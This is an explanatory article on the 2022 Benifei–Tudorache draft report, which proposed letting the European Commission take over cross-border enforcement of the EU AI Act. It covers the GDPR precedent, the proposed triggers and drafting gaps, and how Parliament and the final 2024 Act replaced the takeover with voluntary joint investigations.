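# The Benifei–Tudorache proposal for European Commission enforcement of the AI Act in cross-border cases

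## Why did two members of Parliament want the Commission to enforce the AI Act?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans some uses of AI and sets strict requirements for high-risk AI systems, meaning those in sensitive uses such as hiring or credit scoring, or in regulated products. In April 2022, while the law was still being negotiated, two members of the European Parliament, the Italian Social Democrat Brando Benifei and the Romanian liberal Dragoș Tudorache, proposed an enforcement power for the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission could take over a case when an AI system appeared to break the law in several member states, and national authorities would then have to leave the case to the Commission. The *Draft report on the proposal for a regulation of the European Parliament* (Benifei and Tudorache,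 2022) sets out this power in a proposed new chapter, Articles 68a to 68i.

### Where a draft report stands in the making of an EU law

An EU law of this kind begins as a proposal from the Commission. Parliament, which EU citizens elect directly, and the Council, which represents the national governments, must then agree on the same text. In Parliament, a committee does the detailed work, led by one of its members, the rapporteur. Two committees shared the AI Act, so Benifei and Tudorache were co-rapporteurs, Benifei for the consumer protection committee and Tudorache for the civil liberties committee.

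Their draft report of 20 April 2022 proposed amendments to the Commission's text as a starting point for their colleagues, and other members tabled more amendments that June. According to Parltrack, a site that follows parliamentary files, the committees' final report dates from 22 May 2023 and the full Parliament voted on 14 June 2023. Parliament had no set position until that vote. The Council settles its position separately, and negotiators from Parliament, the Council and the Commission then work out the final text in closed meetings called trilogues. The AI Act came out of that process in 2024.

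The draft report bound nobody, although the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a human rights group that had lobbied for several of the changes (ICCL 2022), welcomed it as the two committees' "negotiating position". The co-rapporteurs described its contents more modestly, as the points on which they "could easily agree". The enforcement chapter is a little surprising in that light, because a social democrat and a liberal evidently had no trouble agreeing to give the Commission a large new power. The proposal caused little stir at first. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Tudorache-Benifei report extends list of systems qualified as ‘high risk’* reports that when the two committees debated the draft on 11 May 2022, members argued about the definition of AI and the burden on innovation. It does not mention a Commission takeover.

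### A cross-border case under the 2021 proposal

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act left enforcement almost entirely to the member states. Each would designate a market surveillance authority, a body that checks products already on the market and can order companies to correct, withdraw or recall them. Governments could give the job to existing authorities. The Commission estimated that each country would need 1 to 25 extra full-time posts. An AI Board of national representatives, chaired by the Commission, would give advice and help the authorities cooperate, but it could not overrule them.

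Take an invented case. A company in Portugal sells employers across the EU a system that ranks job applicants, and the Belgian authority suspects that it discriminates against older people. Under Articles 65 and 66 of the proposal, the case would have run as follows:

1. The Belgian authority evaluates the system against all the requirements of the Act. Since fundamental rights are at stake, it also informs the Belgian bodies that protect them.
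2. If the system fails, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within a reasonable period. The company must take corrective action everywhere in the EU where it has sold the system.
3. Because the problem reaches beyond Belgium, the authority tells the Commission and the other member states what it found and what it ordered.
4. If the company does not do enough in time, the authority provisionally bans or restricts the system in Belgium, or takes it off the Belgian market, and notifies the Commission and the other member states of the measure.
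5. The other governments and the Commission have three months to object. If nobody does, the measure counts as justified, and the authorities of every member state must restrict the system as well.
6. If another government objects, or the Commission thinks the measure contrary to EU law, the Commission consults Belgium and the company. It must decide within nine months of the notification whether the measure was justified. If it was, all member states withdraw the system from their markets. If it was not, Belgium lifts the measure.

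Under this procedure, a single national authority, such as Belgium's, could have started the removal of a Portuguese product from the whole EU market without first asking Portugal.

Benifei and Tudorache kept the procedure and tried to speed it up by cutting the Commission's nine months to three. Under their wording, however, the three months for objections and the three months for the decision both ran from the same notification, so an objection on the last day would have left the Commission no time to decide. A faster ruling also would not have helped if no national authority had opened a case, because every later step depended on that. If the Belgian authority had lacked the staff to look into the hiring system, and the other authorities had left it alone too, the Commission could not have demanded documents from the company, inspected it or fined it. The Commission could only judge measures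 that a member state had already taken against a company. Its remaining option was to sue a member state before the EU's Court of Justice for failing to apply EU law, which was slow and indirect.

### The reasons the co-rapporteurs gave

Benifei and Tudorache gave their reasons in recital 80a and in the explanatory statement at the end of the draft report. Recitals are the introductory paragraphs of a law that explain the purpose of its articles.

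The recital is based on the concern that national action may not be enough to contain the risks of an AI system, or that authorities in different countries may interpret the same rule differently. Either way, people in some member states would be less protected than those in others. The single market would also suffer, since a system that one authority tolerated might be unlawful in another member state. Such inconsistency mattered to companies as much as to the public, and the co-rapporteurs presented consistent enforcement as a condition for "a true Single Market for AI".

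In the explanatory statement, the co-rapporteurs also cited past problems with enforcement under "other governance setups", which they did not name. They wanted the new mechanism to remedy some of these problems.

### The likely precedent: data protection

The best candidate is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which has applied since May 2018. It also relies on national authorities, with a special arrangement called the "one-stop shop" for companies that operate in several countries. *Is Centralised General Data Protection Regulation Enforcement a Constitutional Necessity?* (Brito Bastos and Pałka, 2023) describes how this works. The authority of the country where a company has its main establishment becomes the lead authority. Only the lead authority can decide whether to investigate and issue decisions to the company. Before deciding, it must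 send a draft to the authorities of the other countries concerned, which can object. If it does not accept their objections, it must refer the dispute to the European Data Protection Board, a joint body of the national authorities. The Board settles the disputed points with a binding ruling, but it can rule only on what the lead authority refers to it.

The arrangement suits a company, which deals with one regulator instead of twenty-seven. But it also means that one office can slow enforcement for the whole EU, and many of the largest technology companies have their European seat in Ireland or Luxembourg. In June 2020 the Commission reported that data protection authorities across the EU had increased their staff by 42% and their budgets by 49% between 2016 and 2019, but that those two countries might need more resources than their populations would suggest, according to Insurance Journal's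 *Ireland, Luxembourg Lag in Support for Policing EU Data Privacy Compliance* (2020). ICCL's *2021 DPA report* (2021) counts four draft decisions that the Irish authority sent its European counterparts between May 2018 and May 2021. Spain's authority produced more than ten times as many on a smaller budget. Money alone does not explain the gap, since Ireland's authority by then had the fifth-largest budget of any data protection authority in the EU.

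One complaint against Facebook, for example, took four years to reach a first decision, and the case was still open when Benifei and Tudorache wrote their draft report. The campaign group noyb had complained on behalf of an Austrian and a Belgian user that Facebook had no valid legal basis for using people's data to target advertising. According to Brito Bastos and Pałka, the Irish authority at first meant to side with the company, then proposed a fine of €28 million to €36 million. The European Data Protection Board overruled the authority, and the fine came to €390 million.

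Parliament reviewed the GDPR's first two years in a resolution of 25 March 2021. Members complained of "uneven and sometimes non-existent enforcement", according to Digital Watch's *European Parliament expresses concerns over lack of GDPR enforcement*. Two months later, Parliament voted 541 to 1, with 151 abstentions, to ask the Commission to take legal action against Ireland. The figures come from noyb's *European Parliament calls on Commission to open infringement proceedings against Ireland* (2021), and noyb was an interested party because it had brought some of the complaints. The civil liberties committee, for which Tudorache led the work on the AI Act, had prepared both texts. The Irish Data Protection Commission (2021) had written to the committee about them that March.

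Two months before the draft report, ICCL warned the Commission in a letter, *Flaws in ex-post enforcement in the AI Act* (2022), that the AI proposal would repeat many of the GDPR's problems. It thought the staffing estimate was far too low. It also expected providers (the companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market) from outside the EU to appoint their legal representative in whichever EU country had the weakest authority.

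This evidence makes it very plausible that the co-rapporteurs meant the GDPR by "other governance setups", although they did not say so. The parallel is loose, however. The 2021 proposal had no lead authority, so a slow office in Dublin could not have stopped the Belgian authority from acting on the Belgian market. The danger under the AI Act was that each authority would leave a difficult and expensive case to another.

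### The case for leaving enforcement to the member states

Defenders of national enforcement could reasonably reply that the Commission's own design relied on expertise that national authorities already had. Financial supervisors would check AI in banks, and the authorities that already inspected machinery or toys would check the AI inside them. A central office in Brussels would have to build up that knowledge or borrow it. Tech Policy Press' *The Enforcement Dilemmas in Europe's Digital Rulebook* credits central enforcement with greater consistency and efficiency, and national enforcement with a better fit to local conditions. Governments also want to keep the power for its own sake. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *Can EU plans to centralize AI law enforcement endure pushback* that when the Commission later sought a bigger enforcement role, Italy, Germany and others objected that it would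 undermine their national regulators.

Even the evidence from the GDPR is mixed. In the same March 2021 resolution, Parliament called the law an overall success and saw no need to revise it yet. The EU has since chosen to fix the one-stop shop with common procedural rules for cross-border cases, which start to apply 15 months after their entry into force, according to IAPP's *Ireland's DPC commissioner says long-term effects of cross-border enforcement harmonization uncertain*. Voluntary cooperation, however, has a poor record. National authorities could run joint operations under the GDPR from the start, but the European Commission's *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024) found that they still made little use of them, which the authorities blamed on differences in national procedure.

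Brito Bastos and Pałka accept that the one-stop shop works well enough for a Hungarian pizzeria that misuses the addresses of a few Austrian customers. They want a central EU authority to handle only what they call cases of common European concern, which affect people across the Union or raise hard questions of interpretation. Their article concerns a different law, but Benifei and Tudorache had proposed a similar division in their draft report a year and a half earlier. National authorities would have kept ordinary cases, and the Commission could have stepped in when the harm was widespread or nobody had acted.

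### Three existing models

The co-rapporteurs assembled their mechanism largely from parts of other EU laws, and they named three of them.

The Digital Services Act, which Parliament and the Council were still negotiating in April 2022, sets duties for online services such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. For those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, the Commission itself supervises compliance with the strictest duties. Once it opens proceedings against one of them, national authorities can no longer pursue the same matter. This arrangement was the main model for the takeover. Tudorache later told Agence Europe that the negotiators had looked to the same law when setting the level of fines.

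The Consumer Protection Cooperation Regulation of 2017 obliges national consumer authorities to help one another against traders who break the law across borders. In the largest cases, the Commission can coordinate these authorities, but it cannot investigate or fine a trader. The co-rapporteurs took the term "widespread infringement" from this regulation, where it means roughly a breach that harms people's collective interests in several member states. They gave the Commission a much stronger role in such cases, proposing that it enforce the AI Act itself.

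The Market Surveillance Regulation of 2019 sets the general rules for policing products in the EU. It allows national authorities to enter business premises, carry out unannounced inspections and reverse-engineer a product to check whether it complies. The Commission's 2021 proposal already applied this regulation to AI systems, and Article 74 of the final Act does the same, as Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou (2024) explain in *Market Surveillance and Control of AI Systems in the Union Market*. Benifei and Tudorache wanted the Commission itself to have the powers of a market surveillance authority whenever it took over a case.

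## How would the Commission have taken over a case?

In their draft report, Benifei and Tudorache proposed a new Article 59a, under which national authorities would handle ordinary cross-border cases together. Articles 68a to 68i set out when and how the Commission could take over a case.

### The ordinary route

Each member state would name a single national supervisory authority to lead its work on AI and represent it on the AI Board. Each authority would act only within its own territory. When a case involved two or more of them, the lead authority would be the one in the country where the provider or user had its seat, or where a provider from outside the EU had appointed its representative. "User" was the 2022 term for a company or public body that uses an AI system in its work, which the final Act calls a "deployer".

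The authorities would then have to share all relevant information and try to reach a consensus. If they seriously disagreed, they would have to bring the case to the Board, which would have three months to issue a recommendation. The Board would decide by simple majority, with one vote per member state, and would elect its own chair instead of being chaired by the Commission.

In the explanatory statement, the co-rapporteurs called the Board a place for "arbitration of disputes". This overstated the Board's power, because an authority could ignore its recommendation, unlike a ruling of the European Data Protection Board. The co-rapporteurs thus introduced a lead authority that nobody could overrule. Even so, the lead authority could not have held up a case as easily as Ireland's data protection authority can, because Article 59a did not give it the sole right to investigate. It was also unclear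 which authority would lead. If a Portuguese provider sold a system to a Belgian employer, the authorities of both countries would have qualified.

### The three triggers

Article 68a allowed the Commission to open proceedings, on its own initiative or on the Board's recommendation, in any of three situations:

1. The Commission or the Board had sufficient reason to believe that an AI system broke the Act in a way that amounted to a widespread infringement.
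2. The Commission or the Board had sufficient reason to believe that an AI system posed a risk that affected, or was likely to affect, at least 45 million citizens in the EU.
3. An AI system appeared to have broken any provision of the Act in two or more member states, and the national supervisory authorities there had not taken any action.

The Board had to refer any such case that came to its attention, but the Commission was free to decline it.

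Article 3(44d) gives two alternative definitions of a widespread infringement. The first covers an act or omission that breaches EU law protecting individuals and has harmed, or is likely to harm, the collective interests of people in at least two member states other than the country of origin. The country of origin is where the act or omission originated or took place, where the provider or its representative has its seat or, if the user is at fault, where the user has its seat. The draft report does not define "collective interests", so it is unclear how many people a breach would have to harm.

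The second definition covers a series of similar breaches committed at the same time in at least three member states by the same operator (a provider, user or other company with duties under the Act). An employer with offices in Belgium, Spain and Poland might misuse a hiring tool in all three. Each office would harm only applicants in its own country, but together the breaches would count as widespread. Three unrelated employers making the same mistake would not meet this definition.

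Article 3(44e) adds a "widespread infringement with a Union dimension", which harms people's collective interests in at least two-thirds of the member states (18 of 27), together representing at least two-thirds of the EU's population. Article 68a also mentions this larger kind, but it made no difference because any widespread infringement already allowed the Commission to step in. The distinction matters in the consumer protection regulation, where it helps determine when the Commission coordinates a case.

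The figure of 45 million, about a tenth of the EU's population, matches the threshold in the Digital Services Act. That law counts a service's users, whereas Benifei and Tudorache counted people at risk, who may never have used the system and, like a rejected job applicant, may not know it exists. This trigger required neither a breach of the AI Act nor a cross-border element. Germany, France, Italy and Spain each have more than 45 million inhabitants, so a system used in only one of them could in principle have qualified.

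### A hiring tool in several countries

If the invented Portuguese hiring system unlawfully screened out older people, the Commission's power to take over the case would have depended on where those people lived and what the authorities had done so far.

| Where the system harms applicants | What the authorities have done | Trigger met |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium only | Nothing | None |
| Portugal and Belgium | Nothing | Inaction in two member states |
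| Portugal and Belgium | Portugal has opened an investigation | Probably none |
| Belgium and Spain | Both are investigating | Widespread infringement |
| 18 member states with two-thirds of the EU's population | Several are investigating | Widespread infringement; the Union dimension changes nothing |
| Germany only, with 45 million people at risk | Germany is investigating | Risk to 45 million people |

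Even a very slow investigation in Portugal would probably have prevented the Commission from using the inaction trigger, because an authority that opens a file and then neglects it has still taken some action. The co-rapporteurs also did not specify how long an authority had to do nothing before the trigger applied. The Irish authority had delayed the Facebook complaint but had not refused to investigate it. In a comparable AI case, the Commission would have had to rely on the trigger for widespread infringements, which applied regardless of what the national authorities were doing.

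That left few cases that only the inaction trigger covered. One was harm in the provider's home country and one other, as in the Portuguese and Belgian example. Another was a breach that harmed nobody, such as a failure to enter a system in the EU's public database, because the inaction trigger applied to any provision of the Act. The co-rapporteurs' explanatory statement described the trigger more narrowly, as inaction on an infringement affecting at least three member states. They probably intended two, the number in both Article 68a and recital 80a.

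### From the opening of a case to a decision

Suppose the system harms applicants in Belgium and Spain and the Commission decides to act. It notifies the Board and the company. From then on, the national supervisory authorities can no longer investigate the company or take measures against it unless the Commission asks them to. They must hand over their case file without delay, along with anything they have exchanged with the company or the Board and any other relevant information. In recital 80b, the co-rapporteurs justified these rules as a way to avoid duplicate work, contradictory results and conflicts with *ne bis in idem*, the principle that forbids punishing anyone twice for the same conduct.

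The Commission then gathers its own evidence. It can give the company, or the body that certified the system, at most 15 days to supply information. It can interview anyone who agrees to talk. Its inspectors can arrive unannounced at any premises that the company uses for purposes related to the system, copy documents and ask staff for explanations. Each inspection needs a written authorisation stating its subject and purpose, but Article 68f does not mention a court warrant. Employers that use the system must also submit to inspections.

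Much of this work would not need a visit. The inspectors can examine the system remotely, take samples, test its datasets and algorithms, and reverse-engineer it, working out how it functions from the finished product. Under Article 64, the Commission has full access to the company's training and test data for the system. It can also demand the source code of a high-risk system, if it gives reasons and needs the code to judge whether the system meets the requirements. In the hiring case, the data would probably be more useful than the code, because a system trained on an employer's past decisions can learn to mark down older applicants even if its code never mentions age.

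The Commission could have ordered interim measures before its investigation ended if there was an urgent risk of serious harm to individuals. It would have needed a *prima facie* finding, meaning that the evidence so far pointed to an infringement. The order would have lasted for a fixed period, which the Commission could have renewed.

Before reaching a final decision, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and explain what measures it is considering. If it concludes that the company has broken the Act, it must adopt a non-compliance decision, which orders the company to comply within a reasonable period and to report on the steps it has taken. If the company fails to comply, the Commission can restrict the system or ban it from the market. If the Commission finds no breach, it must formally close the case. It publishes its decisions with the company's name and any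 penalty, while taking account of the company's legitimate interests.

A non-compliance decision could also bring a fine. The co-rapporteurs kept the maximum fines in the Commission's 2021 proposal. These were €30 million or 6% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher, for prohibited practices and breaches of the data quality rules, and €20 million or 4% for most other breaches. The hiring tool could fall into the higher band if its bias came from poor training data. Article 71(8b) added a separate fine of up to 2% of the previous year's turnover for operators that intentionally or negligently obstructed the Commission by missing a deadline to supply information set in a formal decision, failing to correct misleading answers, or refusing an inspection.

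The Commission had no deadline for any of this, whereas the draft report's new Article 68j required national authorities to decide complaints from the public within six months. A takeover could therefore have moved a case to an authority with no obligation to act quickly.

### Flaws in the drafting

The chapter reads as if someone had removed an article late without updating the cross-references. References to the non-compliance decision and to interim measures are one letter too high. Article 68i, for instance, requires the Commission to publish decisions under "Articles 68h and 68i" when the co-rapporteurs must have meant 68g and 68h. Taken literally, this wording would have required the Commission to publish its interim measures but not its final decisions. Article 68a refers to a non-existent Article 67e, and Article 71(8a) to a "Chapter 4" although the enforcement chapter is 3a. Lawyers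 would have corrected such slips before the law was adopted, but the chapter also had more serious problems.

The most serious problem was in the rule on fines, which might have left a company that broke one of the Act's bans better off with the Commission than with a national regulator. The Commission could open proceedings over any AI system, but Article 71(8a) let it impose the main fines only on providers and users of high-risk systems, which are a separate category from prohibited ones. Benifei and Tudorache had themselves moved "predictive policing", the use of AI to forecast who will commit crimes, from the high-risk list to the list of bans. On a literal reading, the Commission could have taken over a case about such a system and prohibited it, but could not have imposed the main fine. The national authority could have imposed that fine only if the Commission had asked it to.

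A second gap concerned systems that were dangerous but lawful. The Commission could open a case because of a risk to 45 million people, even without a breach, but Article 68g required it to close the case if it found no breach. Article 68b mentioned orders to eliminate a risk, but the chapter contained no procedure for issuing one against a company that complied with the Act. National authorities had such a power under Article 67, but after a takeover they could no longer use it on their own initiative.

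The ban on national action was both too broad and too narrow. Article 68a barred an authority from taking "any" measures against the company, even though under recital 80b the authority was meant to remain free to pursue the same company for other conduct. The ban was too narrow because it applied only to the national supervisory authority, while the draft report still allowed a member state to have separate market surveillance authorities if it gave reasons. As the ban was worded, a financial supervisor with that role could have continued its own case against a bank.

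It is also unclear what would have happened to complaints. If a Belgian applicant had complained about the hiring tool, the Belgian authority would still have owed the applicant a decision within six months, but it could no longer have investigated the company once the Commission had taken over the case.

In two places, the recitals contain safeguards that the articles lack. Recital 84a makes the Commission's fines subject to "appropriate limitation periods", after which it could no longer impose them, but no article sets one. Recital 80d allows interim measures only where the harm would be serious and irreparable and no other means could prevent it, while Article 68h requires only urgency and a risk of serious harm. Since the articles are the binding part of an EU law, companies could not have relied on these safeguards with much confidence.

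### Reactions in 2022

PYMNTS's *EU Parliament Discusses AI Act With Agreement in Sight*, a trade press report on the committee debate of 11 May, described the Commission's new role as that of a "European enforcer" with the right to impose hefty fines.

ICCL was the most enthusiastic about the chapter. The co-rapporteurs had adopted most of its recommendations on enforcement, and it recognised its own proposal in Article 68f, on remote inspections and reverse engineering. The co-rapporteurs had also gone further than ICCL's letter to the Commission that February, which had only raised the idea of an EU-level team of experts to support enforcement, perhaps attached to the AI Board.

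ICCL's main criticism was that national authorities, which would still handle most cases, did not receive the same inspection powers. They arguably already had these powers under the Market Surveillance Regulation, but ICCL argued that the Commission's proposal did not adapt them to software, which can often be inspected remotely. It wanted the law to explicitly allow authorities to inspect remotely and without notice. The final Act largely gave ICCL what it wanted, since Article 74(5) allows market surveillance authorities to use their powers of unannounced inspection and reverse engineering remotely.

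Other civil society groups cared more about people's ability to complain. BEUC (2022), the European consumer organisation, welcomed the new rights to complain to a national authority and to take that authority to court. In May, a coalition of groups published a joint assessment, AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society reacts to EP AI Act draft Report*. On enforcement, the coalition praised the stronger and more independent Board and the new duty of national authorities to report prohibited uses of AI, but did not discuss the Commission's takeover power.

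However, the coalition did identify a gap that affected the takeover. It wanted public interest organisations to be able to trigger an investigation when they found violations of fundamental rights. Article 68j gave only people affected by a system the right to complain, and only the Commission or the Board could start a takeover. An organisation with evidence from ten countries about the hiring tool would have had to persuade one of those two bodies to act.

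Industry groups cautiously welcomed the draft report as a whole. *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), published by the technology association CCIA two days after the draft's date, welcomed Parliament's progress and urged further improvements. The German industry federation BDI wrote in its *Comments on the IMCO-LIBE Draft Report on the European AI Act* that many amendments went in the right direction but the text still needed significant changes. Companies have remained concerned about access to source code. In *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026), the European digital industry association DIGITALEUROPE asked lawmakers to remove the adopted Act's provisions on source code access wherever they add burden without improving safety.

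## What did Parliament and the Council put in its place?

Parliament's June 2023 position for negotiations with the Council replaced the proposed Commission takeover of cross-border cases with joint investigations, in which national authorities would work on a case together and keep their own powers. The 2024 Act contains a looser kind of joint investigation, which the Commission can propose and join but cannot impose.

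### The committee amendments of June 2022

Members of the two committees tabled their amendments on 13 June 2022, less than eight weeks after the draft report. Tudorache signed 361 of them, according to Parltrack's *Activities of Dragoş TUDORACHE related to 2021/0106(COD)*. He still supported Article 68a, the takeover provision. He wanted to turn the AI Board into an AI Office with its own budget, a management board and an independent executive director. One of its tasks would have been to give the Commission all the information it needed to decide whether to open proceedings under Article 68a.

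Tudorache also wanted the AI Office to settle disputes. If national authorities seriously disagreed about a cross-border case, the Office would have had three months to issue a binding decision, whereas the draft report had provided only for a recommendation from the Board. But his amendments do not form a single plan, since some kept the Board and one reused the number 68a for the right to complain to a national authority.

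Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, tried to solve the problem of inaction without making the Commission an investigator. His amendments, which Parltrack also lists, resemble the GDPR's one-stop shop, with a lead authority in the country where the provider has its central administration. They would have let the other authorities take up a case themselves or ask the Board for a binding decision if the lead authority failed to use its powers after another authority alerted it, or made a decision that clearly contradicted the Act.

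### The Council's position of December 2022

The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022 and kept enforcement with the member states. According to Brookings' *Key enforcement issues of the AI Act should lead EU trilogue debate*, its text, like the Commission's proposal, let each government appoint as many market surveillance authorities as it liked. For example, a government could have put its labour inspectorate in charge of hiring systems and its education ministry in charge of AI in schools. The Council also allowed any person or organisation to complain to the relevant authority. It substantially changed the AI Board, giving it more autonomy and a stronger role, according to eucrim's *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act*.

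According to Brookings, a single authority can hire specialists more easily than many separate ones can, and it has only one counterpart in most other countries, which helps in cross-border cases. But it would police hiring software while a different body policed hiring by people, and its AI experts would work apart from employment experts.

### An AI Office with its own staff and budget

While Parliament was still working out its position, Benifei and Tudorache circulated compromise amendments that centred their plan on the AI Office. PYMNTS, summarising a report by the news site Euractiv, described the Office as almost an EU agency, a separate legal entity with its own budget and staff. It would be independent of the Commission and accountable to Parliament and the Council. In severe disagreements, it would have three months to issue a binding decision on which authority was competent to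 enforce the Act.

This power was much narrower than a takeover. The Office could have given the hypothetical case of the Portuguese hiring tool to the Belgian authority, but it could not itself have investigated the company if the Belgian authority lacked the staff.

The plan still faced resistance. Conservative members had previously objected to an AI agency because of its cost, PYMNTS reported, although most policymakers seemed to accept that enforcement needed some central element. The centre-right was divided, since Voss, one of its members, had asked for a Board with legal personality and sufficient resources.

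### Parliament's joint investigations

Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its summary of the vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. In the adopted text, the AI Office was still an independent EU body with legal personality, based in Brussels. The Commission had a seat on the office's management board, but only national authorities could vote.

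However, the Office had lost its power to settle disputes and could only mediate. Article 59a, on cross-border cases, required the authorities to seek a consensus but provided no next step if they failed. Parliament also gave the lead role to the authority of the country where the infringement took place. If the hiring tool discriminated against applicants in both Belgium and Spain, each country's authority could have claimed that role.

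Article 66a dealt with joint investigations in three sentences. A national supervisory authority could start the process if it suspected a large-scale infringement by a provider or deployer of a high-risk AI system or a foundation model, Parliament's term for what the Act now calls a general-purpose AI model. The infringement had to meet one of two thresholds:

- It was a widespread infringement with a Union dimension, meaning one across at least two-thirds of the member states.
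- It affected, or was likely to affect, at least 45 million people in more than one member state.

The authority had to inform the AI Office and could ask its counterparts in the countries where the infringement took place to start a joint investigation. The AI Office would provide "central coordination", while the national authorities kept all powers of investigation. Neither the AI Office nor the Commission could start a joint investigation, and Article 66a did not oblige an authority to accept a request.

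Article 66a set a far higher threshold than the draft report had set for a takeover. Under the draft report, any widespread infringement was enough, so a hiring tool that harmed applicants in Belgium and Spain would have qualified. Under Article 66a, the same tool would have qualified only if it affected 45 million people. Parliament may not have intended this, because recital 80a treats an ordinary widespread infringement as sufficient. Article 66a also left out prohibited AI systems, much as the draft report had left them out of the Commission's main power to fine.

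### What happened to the takeover

Parliament's position did not keep any takeover power. Its Articles 68a to 68e are in a chapter with the same number as the old enforcement chapter, but they cover complaints, court action, explanations of decisions and whistleblowers.

The Commission kept its power to review national measures after an objection. Parliament adopted the co-rapporteurs' three-month deadline for this review, which still overlapped completely with the period for objections. For prohibited practices, Parliament shortened the periods to 30 days for objections and 60 days for the Commission's decision, leaving a month between the two deadlines. Article 67 also let the AI Office decide whether a national measure against a lawful but dangerous system was justified, though the next paragraph confusingly treats that decision as the Commission's.

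Parliament tried to prevent inaction by strengthening the national authorities. Each member state had to designate one independent supervisory authority and give it adequate money and staff. These authorities could inspect high-risk systems remotely and without notice, and reverse-engineer them, powers the co-rapporteurs had wanted to give the Commission. Anyone affected by an AI system could complain to the authority, and could go to court if it ignored the complaint or gave no update for three months.

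A court could therefore have made an idle authority deal with a complaint, but someone had to complain first. As Brookings pointed out, people may struggle to tell that an AI system has harmed them, and organisations such as noyb can take on only a few cases.

Neither the adopted text nor Parliament's summary explains why the Commission takeover disappeared, even though recital 80a still contains the co-rapporteurs' argument that national action may not be enough. The draft report used this argument to support enforcement by the Commission, but Parliament's position uses it to support joint investigations by the same national authorities whose action might be insufficient.

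The cost of a new agency is only a partial explanation, since the Commission already existed, although it would have needed more staff. Judging from the sequence of texts, it seems more likely that the political groups could agree on the AI Office as the central element, and then reduced its powers to reach a majority.

Parliament left open a return to stronger central enforcement. Five years after the Act began to apply, the Commission would have to assess how well enforcement was working and, where appropriate, propose changes, which could include an EU agency.

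### The trilogue outcome

Parliament, the Council and the Commission reached a deal on 8 December 2023. They kept the name "AI Office" but gave it to a part of the Commission, without legal personality or a management board. They also kept the AI Board, which Parliament had wanted to replace, as the body of member state representatives. They dropped the lead authority for cross-border cases, and governments could still appoint several market surveillance authorities, as the Council had wanted.

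The negotiators gave the Commission six months to decide when it reviews national measures, between the nine months in the original proposal and Parliament's three. That also removed the overlap with the period for objections. They kept the 30- and 60-day periods for prohibited practices and the later assessment of whether the EU needs an agency, which is now due by 2 August 2031.

When it announced the deal, the Council gave one reason for placing an AI Office in the Commission, which was that the new rules on general-purpose AI models needed enforcement at EU level. That explains the Commission's powers over those models, but not why national authorities were left to deal with high-risk systems that cause harm in several countries.

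The Commission takeover was dropped partly because Parliament, where the idea had originated, no longer asked for it. Time was also short. Brookings had noted that summer that the Commission wanted to finish the Act by the end of 2023, before the European elections, and that enforcement had received relatively little discussion.

### Widespread infringement as a reporting deadline

The Act kept the co-rapporteurs' definition of a widespread infringement almost unchanged, as Article 3(61), but dropped the definition of an infringement "with a Union dimension". The remaining definition no longer determines who investigates. It is used only in Article 73(3), which sets a deadline for reporting serious incidents. Parliament had wanted companies to report every serious incident within 72 hours, while the Commission had proposed 15 days. The Act normally allows 15 days, but gives providers only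 two days to report a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

If the Portuguese company learned that its tool was unlawfully rejecting older applicants in Belgium and Spain, it would have two days to tell the authorities there. Those authorities would have to take appropriate measures within seven days and notify the Commission immediately. The Commission would learn of the case early, but the report would not allow it to take the case over. The two-day deadline depends on the company recognising that it has probably broken the law in several countries, which it has little incentive to do quickly.

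### How a joint investigation differs from a takeover

Under Article 74(11) and recital 160, market surveillance authorities and the Commission can propose joint activities, including joint investigations, on specific categories of high-risk AI systems that present a serious risk in two or more member states. National authorities can carry these out with or without the Commission, and the AI Office helps coordinate them.

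| | Takeover (draft report, 2022) | Joint investigation (Parliament, 2023) | Joint investigation (Act, 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start it | The Commission | A national supervisory authority, by request | A market surveillance authority or the Commission, by proposal |
| Threshold | Widespread infringement, risk to 45 million people, or inaction in two member states | Infringement with a Union dimension, or one affecting 45 million people in more than one member state | Serious risk from a category of high-risk systems in two or more member states |
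| Can a national authority refuse? | No, it must hand over its file | Yes | Yes |
| Who investigates | The Commission | National authorities | National authorities, with or without the Commission |
| Who can fine the company | The Commission | National authorities | National authorities |

The Act sets a much lower threshold than Parliament's version and, unlike that version, lets the Commission propose joint activities. But it refers to Article 9 of the Market Surveillance Regulation, under which authorities "may agree" on such activities. If the Commission proposes an investigation of hiring systems, for example, every national authority can decline. Joint activities can also aim to raise awareness or give guidance, so one may end without action against any company.

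Suppose Belgium and Spain agree to investigate hiring systems and Portugal refuses. The two authorities can pool their findings, and each can use them in its own proceedings. Their joint investigation would not oblige the Portuguese authority to search a provider's offices in Lisbon. If Belgium then restricts that provider's system, the restriction can still take effect in the rest of the EU through the ordinary procedure for national measures. If Portugal objects, the Commission decides.

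Belgium and Spain would also decide separately whether to fine the company. For most breaches of the rules on high-risk systems, the Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Each authority must take account of fines that others have already imposed for the same infringement. The Commission could take part in the whole investigation but could not fine the provider of the hiring tool, because the 2024 Act lets it fine only providers of general-purpose AI models.

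## What can the AI Office do now, and which cases does it miss?

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to fine providers of some AI systems as well as providers of general-purpose AI models. The AI Office's jurisdiction depends on who developed the system and where it runs. If an independent developer's hiring tool harms applicants in every member state, the case normally stays with the national authorities.

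### Who supervises what

Under Article 88, only the Commission can enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. Providers have had to follow those rules since August 2025, but for the first year the AI Office could not enforce them and relied on "technical compliance dialogues". It can now also demand information, request access to a model to evaluate it, require measures against risks, have a model restricted or recalled, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, dialogue remains the AI Office's first choice.

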